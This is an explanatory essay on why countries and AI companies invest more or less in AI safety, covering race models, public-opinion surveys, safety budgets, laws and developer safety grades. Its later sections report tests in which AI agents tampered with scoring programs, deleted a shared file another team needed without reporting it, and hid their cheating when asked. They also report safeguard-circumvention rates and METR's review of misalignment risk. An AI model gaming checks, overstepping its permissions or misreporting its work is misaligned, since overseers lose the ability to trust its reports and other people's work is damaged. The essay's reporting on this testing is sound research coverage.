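Money for safety may also be a poor substitute for time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three competing AI companies. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's earlier example. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% would lower the chance only to 54%. A common limit on how much they spend on making AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

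Gan assumed the racing speed and the 75%, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparison still shows why a rich company or government could spend heavily on safety research and remain in great danger. An agreement that covered only safety audits, such as the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model.

### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

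Gan's companies go too fast because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and each bears only part of the harm that its speed might cause. These two reasons correspond roughly to the two benchmarks for underinvestment.

The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. These figures are averages, because the contest's share depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. So if the danger is fairly low, reassuring rivals might remove less than half of the difference in risk.

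One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common limit, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that ideal open-source development, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately, would slow the companies to the coordinated pace. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger from its own research. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and publishing would also help foreign competitors. Sharing discoveries is different from revealing who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

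### When safety helps a country win

Safety doesn't always slow a competitor down, because customers may insist on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which need to be both capable and safe to attract buyers. In such cases *θ* may be low or even negative, and competition can encourage safety.

The same could be true of military AI that has to follow orders, since commanders have little use for a drone that attacks their own side. But this argument works best for failures that buyers or commanders notice. An AI system that performed well for a year and then escaped human control would look like a good product until it was too late to stop it.

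Spending on safety can also discourage a rival from racing. In a second model, Currie lets the leader choose how much to spend on safety and capability. The follower is more willing to accept defeat if it expects the winner's AI to be safe, so the leader can discourage it by spending more on either safety or capability. As a result, a leader sometimes spends more on safety in a race than a planner would with no rival, although the overall risk is still higher in the race. For example, China might agree not to race if the United States took precautions that China could see and trust.

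However, Stafford and colleagues found that when countries are holding back from the most dangerous technologies, making the technologies somewhat safer can lead those countries to go ahead, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

### Whether fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut alignment work to the lowest level they can tolerate. This follows from the assumption that governments care more about relative power than about safety, because defeat seems immediate and a loss of control seems distant.

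Other models reach a less gloomy conclusion by giving more weight to the disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues imagine two countries that can either pause or race towards AI far more capable than people, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced. What they do depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be:

- If it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
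- If it matters less to them than losing the race, both race. This is most likely when they are close together.
- In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

Pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when the countries are less sure that such AI is possible. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause could be in each country's own interest, but that the conditions for one currently look limited. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such AI until scientists agree that it can be safe. This is a reason to examine the group's claim that fear of AI is rising enough to make a pause realistic, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

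Wealth could lead countries to choose more safety if richer ones think they would lose more in a catastrophe, relative to what they could gain. Security could do so by making defeat less frightening. A rich country might still race if it expected a rival to dominate it, and a poorer one might pause if it trusted its neighbours.

Fudenberg and Koh show how restraint could last without a formal agreement. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible once AI capabilities get ahead of it. Two firms can race, or they can "pace", where the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Only racing lasts if the risk is low, and only pacing if it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

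Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, but safety research could keep up with only half that speed. Pacing would then lower their profit growth by ten percentage points a year. Two equally matched firms would both be better off pacing if the hazard rate from racing were above about 10% a year. Firms have more reason to pace when safety research is faster, or when they are more patient and so care more about the profits a disaster would destroy. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

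In Currie's model, more dangerous AI can raise the chance of surviving a race. If *σ* doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 in the starting case, the follower gives up much sooner. The leader uses about 41 units instead of 140, and the chance of survival rises from 25% to 44%.

But this happens only if the follower knows about the danger. If *σ* is 0.02 but the follower believes it is 0.01, the follower keeps racing for as long as before. The leader still has to use 140 units, even if it knows the truth, and the chance of survival falls to 6%.

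## Whether people in richer and safer countries worry more about AI

In the race models, how much risk a country takes depends partly on how dangerous it believes AI is. If safety is a luxury, people in rich and secure countries might worry about AI the most. The survey evidence for this is weak. People in richer countries seem more worried in some surveys and less worried in others, and within a country, better-off people usually worry less. There is a little more evidence that security matters, because South Korea and Israel, which both face military threats, are among the least worried countries, but there are other explanations for this.

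### What people told the pollsters

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked adults in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States and 5,023 Americans between January and June 2025. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

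Sixteen of the countries are high-income and nine are middle-income. The median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 36% in the high-income group and 31% in the middle-income group. A rough calculation using World Bank figures for GDP per person in 2024 gives a correlation of about 0.3 between income and concern, which could easily be chance with only 25 countries. The correlation between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was much stronger, at 0.81.

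Many countries don't fit the idea that richer people worry more:

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 53% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
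| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

Brazilians are about as worried as Australians, who are several times richer, and South Koreans are less worried than Kenyans.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found a larger gap between rich and poor countries. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In advanced economies, 39% of people trusted AI systems and 65% accepted their use, compared with 57% and 84% in emerging economies. Trust isn't quite the opposite of worry, though, since most people in the study felt both optimistic and worried.

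The opposite pattern appears in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), which covers 125,911 people in 121 countries. Interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, and asked whether it would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" over the next 20 years. Africans were the most pessimistic:

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
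|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

These rankings can change quickly. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports that 47.7% of Americans in the 2019 poll expected AI to be mostly harmful. By 2021 that share had fallen to 34%, although the average for all countries in both polls had fallen only from 30% to 28%.

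The 2021 answers also came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation polled 143,459 people in 140 countries in 2025, but its *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) mentions AI only as a subject of earlier polls. The priorities for the new poll were climate change, dangerous weather and disaster warnings.

### Who answers, and how

The surveys probably disagree partly because they reached different people. Gillespie and colleagues recruited people online, and 80% of those in emerging economies said they used AI regularly. Poushter and colleagues surveyed adults in middle-income countries at about the same time, mostly face to face, and found that between 25% and 49% in each country had never heard of AI. An online survey in a poor country misses many of these people.

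Online surveys miss people without internet access, who are probably warier of AI. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. Only 22% of people in low-income economies had used the internet in the previous month. An online survey can therefore make people in a poor country seem keener on AI than they are, which would exaggerate the gap that Gillespie and colleagues found.

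Low response rates may also skew samples in rich countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that the 2025 World Risk Poll had a median response rate of 72% in Eastern Africa but only 3% in Northern and Western Europe, where interviewers work by telephone. If people who distrust technology are also more likely to hang up on a pollster, surveys will understate concern in rich countries. Weighting the answers by age and education may not correct for this.

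People who haven't heard of AI may also give no answer. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians didn't answer the question about concern, compared with 1% of Americans. Leaving out everyone who didn't answer narrows the gap between high- and middle-income countries only slightly, from five percentage points to about four.

People in different countries may also mean different things by the same answer. In South Korea, 61% chose the middle option of being equally concerned and excited, which could mean strong mixed feelings or a polite refusal to take sides. Counting only people who took a side, the share who are more concerned than excited rises from 16% to 42% in South Korea and from 50% to 83% in the United States, so Americans still look much more worried.

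### Expected gains, age and trust

People may worry less about AI if they expect to gain more from it. In emerging economies, 82% of people reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* quotes Gillespie, who attributes this to the greater relative benefits and opportunities AI offers people in emerging economies. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, across 30 countries surveyed, excitement about AI tended to be highest where people most expected it to help their economy, such as in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia.

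Lloyd's Register Foundation gives a similar explanation for the opposite result. It suggests that people in countries that develop AI expect to share in the profits, while people in countries that only buy it expect more disruption than benefit, including job losses. That fits Japan and South Korea, where large majorities in 2021 thought AI would mostly help. Both explanations could be right if worry depends on how much people expect to gain from AI rather than on how rich they already are.

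The United States is an awkward case for both, because it leads in AI and its people are unusually worried. The foundation points to religion as an explanation. In 2021, 58% of Americans said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe. Of these religious Americans, 25% thought AI would mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. But in Northern and Western Europe as a whole, 48% thought so, so religion can't fully explain the difference.

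Age could account for much of the small gap between rich and poor countries. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned, by as much as 41 percentage points in Greece. Rich countries tend to have older populations. If 40% of people over 50 and 20% of younger adults were mainly concerned in every country, concern would be 30% where half of adults are over 50 and 25% where a quarter are. That five-point gap is the same size as the one between the high- and middle-income medians, though the example assumes income has no effect.

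Trust in government seems to matter more than wealth. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between concern about AI and trust in one's own country to regulate it is about −0.5. Greeks trust their country the least and are among the most worried, while Indians trust theirs the most and are among the least worried. This doesn't prove that trust reduces worry, because some people may be hopeful about everything to do with AI. People who were excited about AI also tended to have more trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate it.

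In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. So more news about AI doesn't obviously make people more afraid, though none of these surveys measured what people had read or watched.

### Richer and poorer people in the same country

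Comparisons within countries mostly suggest that wealth does not make people worry more about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes, younger people, and people who had been to university trusted AI more. In about half of the countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Lower-income people were also warier of AI in the 2021 World Risk Poll, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

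In the Melbourne study, people in richer countries trust AI less, but richer people within a country trust it more. Both can be true because Germany and India differ in age, government and industry as well as income, whereas two Germans with different incomes share a government and watch much the same news. The result for individuals means that the lower trust in advanced economies is unlikely to be a direct effect of having more money.

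Poorer people may worry more because they have less protection, such as savings and a secure job, against losing a few months' wages. The 2021 World Risk Poll found a similar pattern in worries about personal data online. Internet users worried more about theft and misuse of their data if they were less financially secure or lived in countries where the rule of law was weaker. In Central and Western Africa, 62% of internet users were very worried about data theft.

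Discrimination may have a similar effect. In 16 countries, including Sweden and Israel, people who had experienced discrimination because of their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to think AI would mostly do harm.

Richer people could worry less because they think they face less danger, and still be willing to pay more for the same protection, as studies of the value of a statistical life suggest.

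Concern can also change much faster than income. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. That increase is three times the gap between the high- and middle-income medians. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who agreed that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks was higher in 2025 than in 2022.

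### Countries under military threat

South Korea and Israel were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Both are rich and have hostile neighbours. In Australia and Canada, which are also rich but much safer, 49% and 45% were mainly concerned. This is consistent with military threat making people worry less about AI, perhaps because they have more urgent fears or hope that AI will protect them.

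But in Poland, which borders Ukraine and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, 37% were mainly concerned, slightly more than in the median country. South Korea and Israel also have large technology industries, which could explain their enthusiasm just as well. South Koreans were the most optimistic of all in 2021, when 70% thought AI would mostly help. Japan and several Nordic countries were close behind.

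The Nordic and Baltic countries allow a slightly better comparison because they are more alike. In 2021, 19% of people in Finland and 20% in Estonia, which both border Russia, thought AI would mostly do harm, compared with 18% in Denmark and 14% in Iceland, which don't border it. These differences are too small to show that a threatening neighbour affects concern in either direction, since a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. The poll also came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which greatly increased the sense of danger in Finland and Estonia.

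Alliances might matter as well. In 2025, 70% of Israelis and 58% of South Koreans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% in the median country. Israel and South Korea depend on American military support, so their people may be more comfortable with powerful AI when an ally controls much of it. But in Poland, another American ally, the figure was 37%, the same as the median.

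Poushter and colleagues didn't survey Taiwan or Ukraine, and their question was about AI in daily life. Someone in Seoul could welcome AI in hospitals and still fear North Korean drones. A better test would measure concern about several kinds of AI danger separately.

Fear of rival countries doesn't seem to have replaced concern about AI. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 rich and emerging countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026).

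### Whether worried people want AI to slow down

People can want rules for AI without being especially worried about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought regulation was necessary, while 54% were wary of trusting AI. Only 43% thought existing laws were adequate, and 76% expected international laws. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI needs regulation, and the rules they have in mind may concern privacy or fake news rather than catastrophe. For example, 87% wanted laws and fact-checking to combat AI-generated misinformation.

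Support for rules also doesn't imply support for slowing AI down. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it would affect. But that question was about jobs and industries. Someone who would let AI replace travel agents might still want a long delay before the release of a system that could help make a pandemic virus.

People can worry about AI and still want their country to lead in it. In the same June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that found 52% of Americans mainly concerned, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Americans were also three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say their own country was. In the race models, believing that a rival is ahead can encourage a country to take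 risks.

None of these surveys measured how much people would pay for safer AI, so their results can't be used to calculate an income elasticity. Concern can't be used as a measure of willingness to pay, because it also depends on the benefits people expect. Suppose one person expects AI to bring benefits worth $1,000 a year and would pay $400 to remove its dangers. That person would probably tell a pollster they were mainly excited. A second person, who expects benefits worth only $50 and would pay $100 to remove the dangers, is mainly concerned but would pay a quarter as much for safety.

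A survey could measure willingness to pay directly by asking people in several countries whether they would accept a specific tax increase to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by a stated amount. Researchers would vary the tax at random to find the most that people would pay. If people with incomes of $60,000 would pay $200 on average, and those with incomes of $10,000 would pay $50, the income elasticity would be about 0.8.

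The survey would have to state the size of the risk, or a difference in beliefs about AI could look like an effect of income. It would also have to test several sizes of risk reduction, since survey answers tend to vary too little with the size of the reduction. Interviews in poor countries would need to be face to face, and many respondents there would be hearing about AI for the first time.

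## What governments and AI developers do about safety

Wealth explains only some of what governments and companies do about AI safety, judging by their budgets, laws and test results. Britain spends about 60 times as large a share of its economy on its national AI testing body as the United States does, though the United States is richer. Among the leading AI developers, the two with the best safety grades were still losing money in 2025.

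### What governments spend

Several governments have set up bodies to test AI models and study their dangers, and Stanford HAI reports that they have spread to more countries. The largest may be Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $11.0 million, according to a presentation by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

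In 2024, Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that received S$50 million in 2022. India set aside about ₹205 million for "safe and trusted AI" in a five-year programme approved in 2024. The table spreads each sum evenly over five years.

| Country | GDP per person, 2024 | Yearly budget | Budget per $1 million of GDP |
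|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $91,000 | S$10 million | $13 |
| United States | $86,000 | $11 million | $0.36 |
| Canada | $54,000 | C$10 million | $3 |
| United Kingdom | $53,000 | £66 million | $22 |
| India | $2,700 | ₹41 million | $0.12 |

All of these are tiny. Even Britain's budget is only 0.0022% of GDP, whereas Jones's spending model called for several percent.

India fits the claim that poorer countries do less about AI safety. About 0.2% of its AI programme's budget goes to safety, and most of the rest pays for things like computing power and start-ups. But the United States spends far less on safety than Britain, even though it is much richer per person.

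With so few countries, the estimate depends on which two are compared. The income elasticity of safety spending per person is about 2.8 between India and Britain, which would make AI safety a strong luxury good. It is about 1.3 between India and the United States, and about −7 between Britain and the United States, which would mean that countries cut their safety budgets sharply as they get richer. None of these is a sensible estimate of how income affects safety spending, because each also reflects every other difference between the two countries.

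The budgets also leave out a lot of government and company work on AI. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement as a whole, and counting all of it would raise the American figure to about $1.80 per $1 million of GDP. American intelligence agencies also test AI, but their budgets are secret. Most of the leading developers are American, so a large part of the country's safety effort takes place inside companies.

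Other places are harder to put in the table because their safety bodies belong to larger organisations. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it promotes AI as well as regulating it. The Japanese and South Korean institutes are parts of bigger technology agencies, and each was planned to have about 30 people. China's counterpart is a network of existing universities and laboratories.

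### What the law requires

A government can also make developers pay for safety. A law that requires testing costs the state little, so a poor country can afford one more easily than it can afford a laboratory full of experts. These were the main duties in early 2026:

| Place | Binding duties on developers |
|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
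| South Korea | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks |
| China | Public services that could influence opinion need a safety assessment and registration |
| United States | No general federal duty; California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| Vietnam | Safety duties depend on how risky a system's use is |
| Japan | A 2025 law asks companies to cooperate, without penalties |
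| United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore, India | No general AI safety law for the most capable models |

Britain has the biggest testing budget in the first table but no such law, while Vietnam, where income per person is less than $5,000, has one. Spending and regulation can substitute for each other, so a ranking based on only one would be misleading.

Countries under military threat don't stand out as careless about AI safety either. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy and regulates its largest AI models, while Canada is one of the most secure countries and has no equivalent law, because its proposed AI law died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. But the South Korean law is mild. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. European regulators can fine a developer up to 3% of its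 worldwide revenue.

A country's AI safety rules may depend more on whether it hosts developers than on how rich it is. A country with no company that trains the largest models has almost nothing to lose from strict rules for such companies. The United States has the most to lose, which could help explain why Congress has been slow to pass any.

### China's rules and its developers

China is an especially useful case because its income per person is about one-sixth of America's, it regards the United States as a strategic rival, and its developers are close to the AI frontier. If poverty and insecurity both discouraged work on safety, we would expect China to do very little.

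China regulated chatbots before almost any other government. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of generative AI services that could influence public opinion and register them with the authorities. An official standard requires each company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers try.

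Most of these 31 risks concern what a model says, such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination or false advertising. A model could pass and still be able to help someone make a pandemic virus. The rules are strong evidence that a middle-income country will regulate AI when its government sees AI as a threat, but they mainly address the threat of political unrest.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

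The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that three of China's leading AI developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had not published a safety framework, a document explaining which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The experts who did the grading thought the companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. They described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk.

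Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek do some of their own safety testing. Alibaba has separate safety teams for its models and for the company as a whole, and discloses more than its peers about how often its models misbehave. Z.ai has built some safety research into its products. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, and judged the model about as safe as one that OpenAI had released in 2024.

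American testers at CAISI, however, reported the same month that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is large, but CAISI may not be impartial, since it works for a rival government and part of its job is to promote American AI.

It is hard to know whether Chinese developers do less about safety or just publish less. The index relies on public documents and a company survey, so a firm that did extensive tests for a Chinese regulator and kept the results private would get little credit for them. Even if Chinese developers do less, national income isn't the only possible reason. A company whose models are less capable than the best American ones has less need to test for dangers that only the best models pose. It may also have few spare chips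 for testing, because the United States restricts their sale to China. Rivalry between the two countries could therefore limit safety testing however much people in China were willing to pay for it.

### How the developers compare

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. A score of 4 is an A and a score below about 0.7 is an F. The scores in the table come from this index and the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

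| Developer | Home | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American owner | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 | C− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | 1.12 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | 0.98 | D− |
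| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, which is what one would expect if richer countries took more care. But the top three account for most of the difference. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a little above the Chinese companies. Mistral comes last, although France is more than three times as rich per person as China and the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. (European regulators couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the rules may not have had much effect by June.)

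A company's own wealth explains even less. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost billions of dollars in 2025 but came first and second, ahead of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta in third and fourth, which are among the most profitable companies in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't poor in every sense, because investors kept funding them, but their lead probably has more to do with their history. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and OpenAI began as a non-profit meant to make AI benefit everyone.

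Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of wealth from those of nationality, history and size. One rich company with a bad grade is enough to show that wealth doesn't guarantee a good one. Finding out whether wealth helps on average would take a much larger sample, but only a few companies train models of this kind.

The fall in most scores since the winter is also hard to interpret because the institute added Mistral and two new indicators, and different experts may grade more harshly.

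Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the change as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

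The race models predict this retreat, although most of these companies have also expanded their published frameworks. The retreat happened while AI was attracting heavy investment, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to explain it.

### Whether good grades mean safe models

A safety framework lowers risk only if it changes how models behave. Since December 2026, the security company Gray Swan has published its own test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios.

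*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
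| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results broadly agree with the safety index. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and xAI did badly in both. But Google, one of the richest companies in the world, made the model that cheated most. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a bigger difference than most of those between companies. The model with the highest rate belongs to Flash, Google's cheaper line, and Google may have chosen to spend less on preventing cheating in it, although it could afford to spend more.

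National wealth doesn't explain the ranking either. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that models with freely downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot ranked among the worst. Nvidia is a very profitable American company, and the other two are Chinese.

Small differences in this test mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers, so it has a financial interest in staying on good terms with some of the companies it ranks.

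Even the more careful developers have not solved the safety problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Outside reviews of Anthropic, the top company in the index, show how far a company's published safety efforts can differ from its actual safety. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a published report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the report.

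The first review considered whether the models might pursue their own aims when the stakes were high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

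The risk may have been low partly because AI models were not yet very capable. If so, the danger would grow as a company's models became more capable, even if its safety effort stayed the same.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have passed the level of ability that Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

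These reviews are also evidence of effort by Anthropic, since it let outsiders look for faults and publish what they found. For the first review, METR saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A developer that allowed no such review might have worse problems unknown to outsiders, so counting published faults would put more open developers at a disadvantage. Companies whose models are less safe than their documents suggest can also score too well if they are judged by their published policies.

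### When governments give rivalry as the reason

Rivalry has been cited as a reason both to loosen AI rules and to test AI more strictly. The United States has done both within 18 months.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025, and three days later he replaced it with one that made it American policy to maintain "global AI dominance". The following week, Trump called the success of DeepSeek's new model a "wake up call" and urged American companies to focus on winning. Quinn, a writer for the technology site DIGIT, saw this as a dramatic move away from the previous government's caution. But Trump had revoked Biden's order before he made the remark, so DeepSeek can't have been the original reason for revoking it.

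Economic rivalry had a similar effect in Europe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive. The Commission also pointed out that the technical standards companies would need weren't ready. The proposal kept the separate duties on the most capable models.

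By June 2026 the American government had become more worried about what AI models could do. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires security agencies to set up secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp change of direction.

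The same order cites freedom from "overly burdensome regulation" as a reason for America's lead in AI, and it rules out using its testing section to create compulsory licences. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains this mix of testing and light regulation by noting that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government that sees AI in both ways will want to know what a model can do to its enemies and to itself, but it will also want the model soon.

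Rivalry can help fund testing. NIST has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. Its stated aims include spreading American AI abroad and securing American "dominance over foreign competitors". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Even with the full increase, CAISI would get about $0.91 per $1 million of GDP, about one twenty-fourth of the British rate.

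In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that the US government has gone beyond voluntary measures at least once. In June, according to Mills, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Weak safeguards had become a security problem because foreigners might use the models. The requirement gave Anthropic a commercial reason to strengthen the safeguards, since it stood to lose foreign sales.

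A threat from abroad can increase demand for some kinds of AI safety, especially protection against dangers that an enemy could exploit, such as hacking. The American order doesn't cover AI that escapes human control, and China's compulsory tests concentrate on political speech. Each government has tested most carefully for the danger it already feared. Loss of control would harm both countries, but neither can blame it on an enemy, so preventing it may be harder to justify as a matter of national security.

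Stated reasons are also weak evidence about motives. A politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons can mention China to win votes, and an agency can mention it to get a bigger budget. Companies have an interest in arguing that rules will help their foreign competitors. A better test would compare what a government does before and after a sudden change in the threat, while little else changes. The American reversals don't allow this comparison, because the president changed in 2025 and the models became far better at hacking before the order of June 2026.

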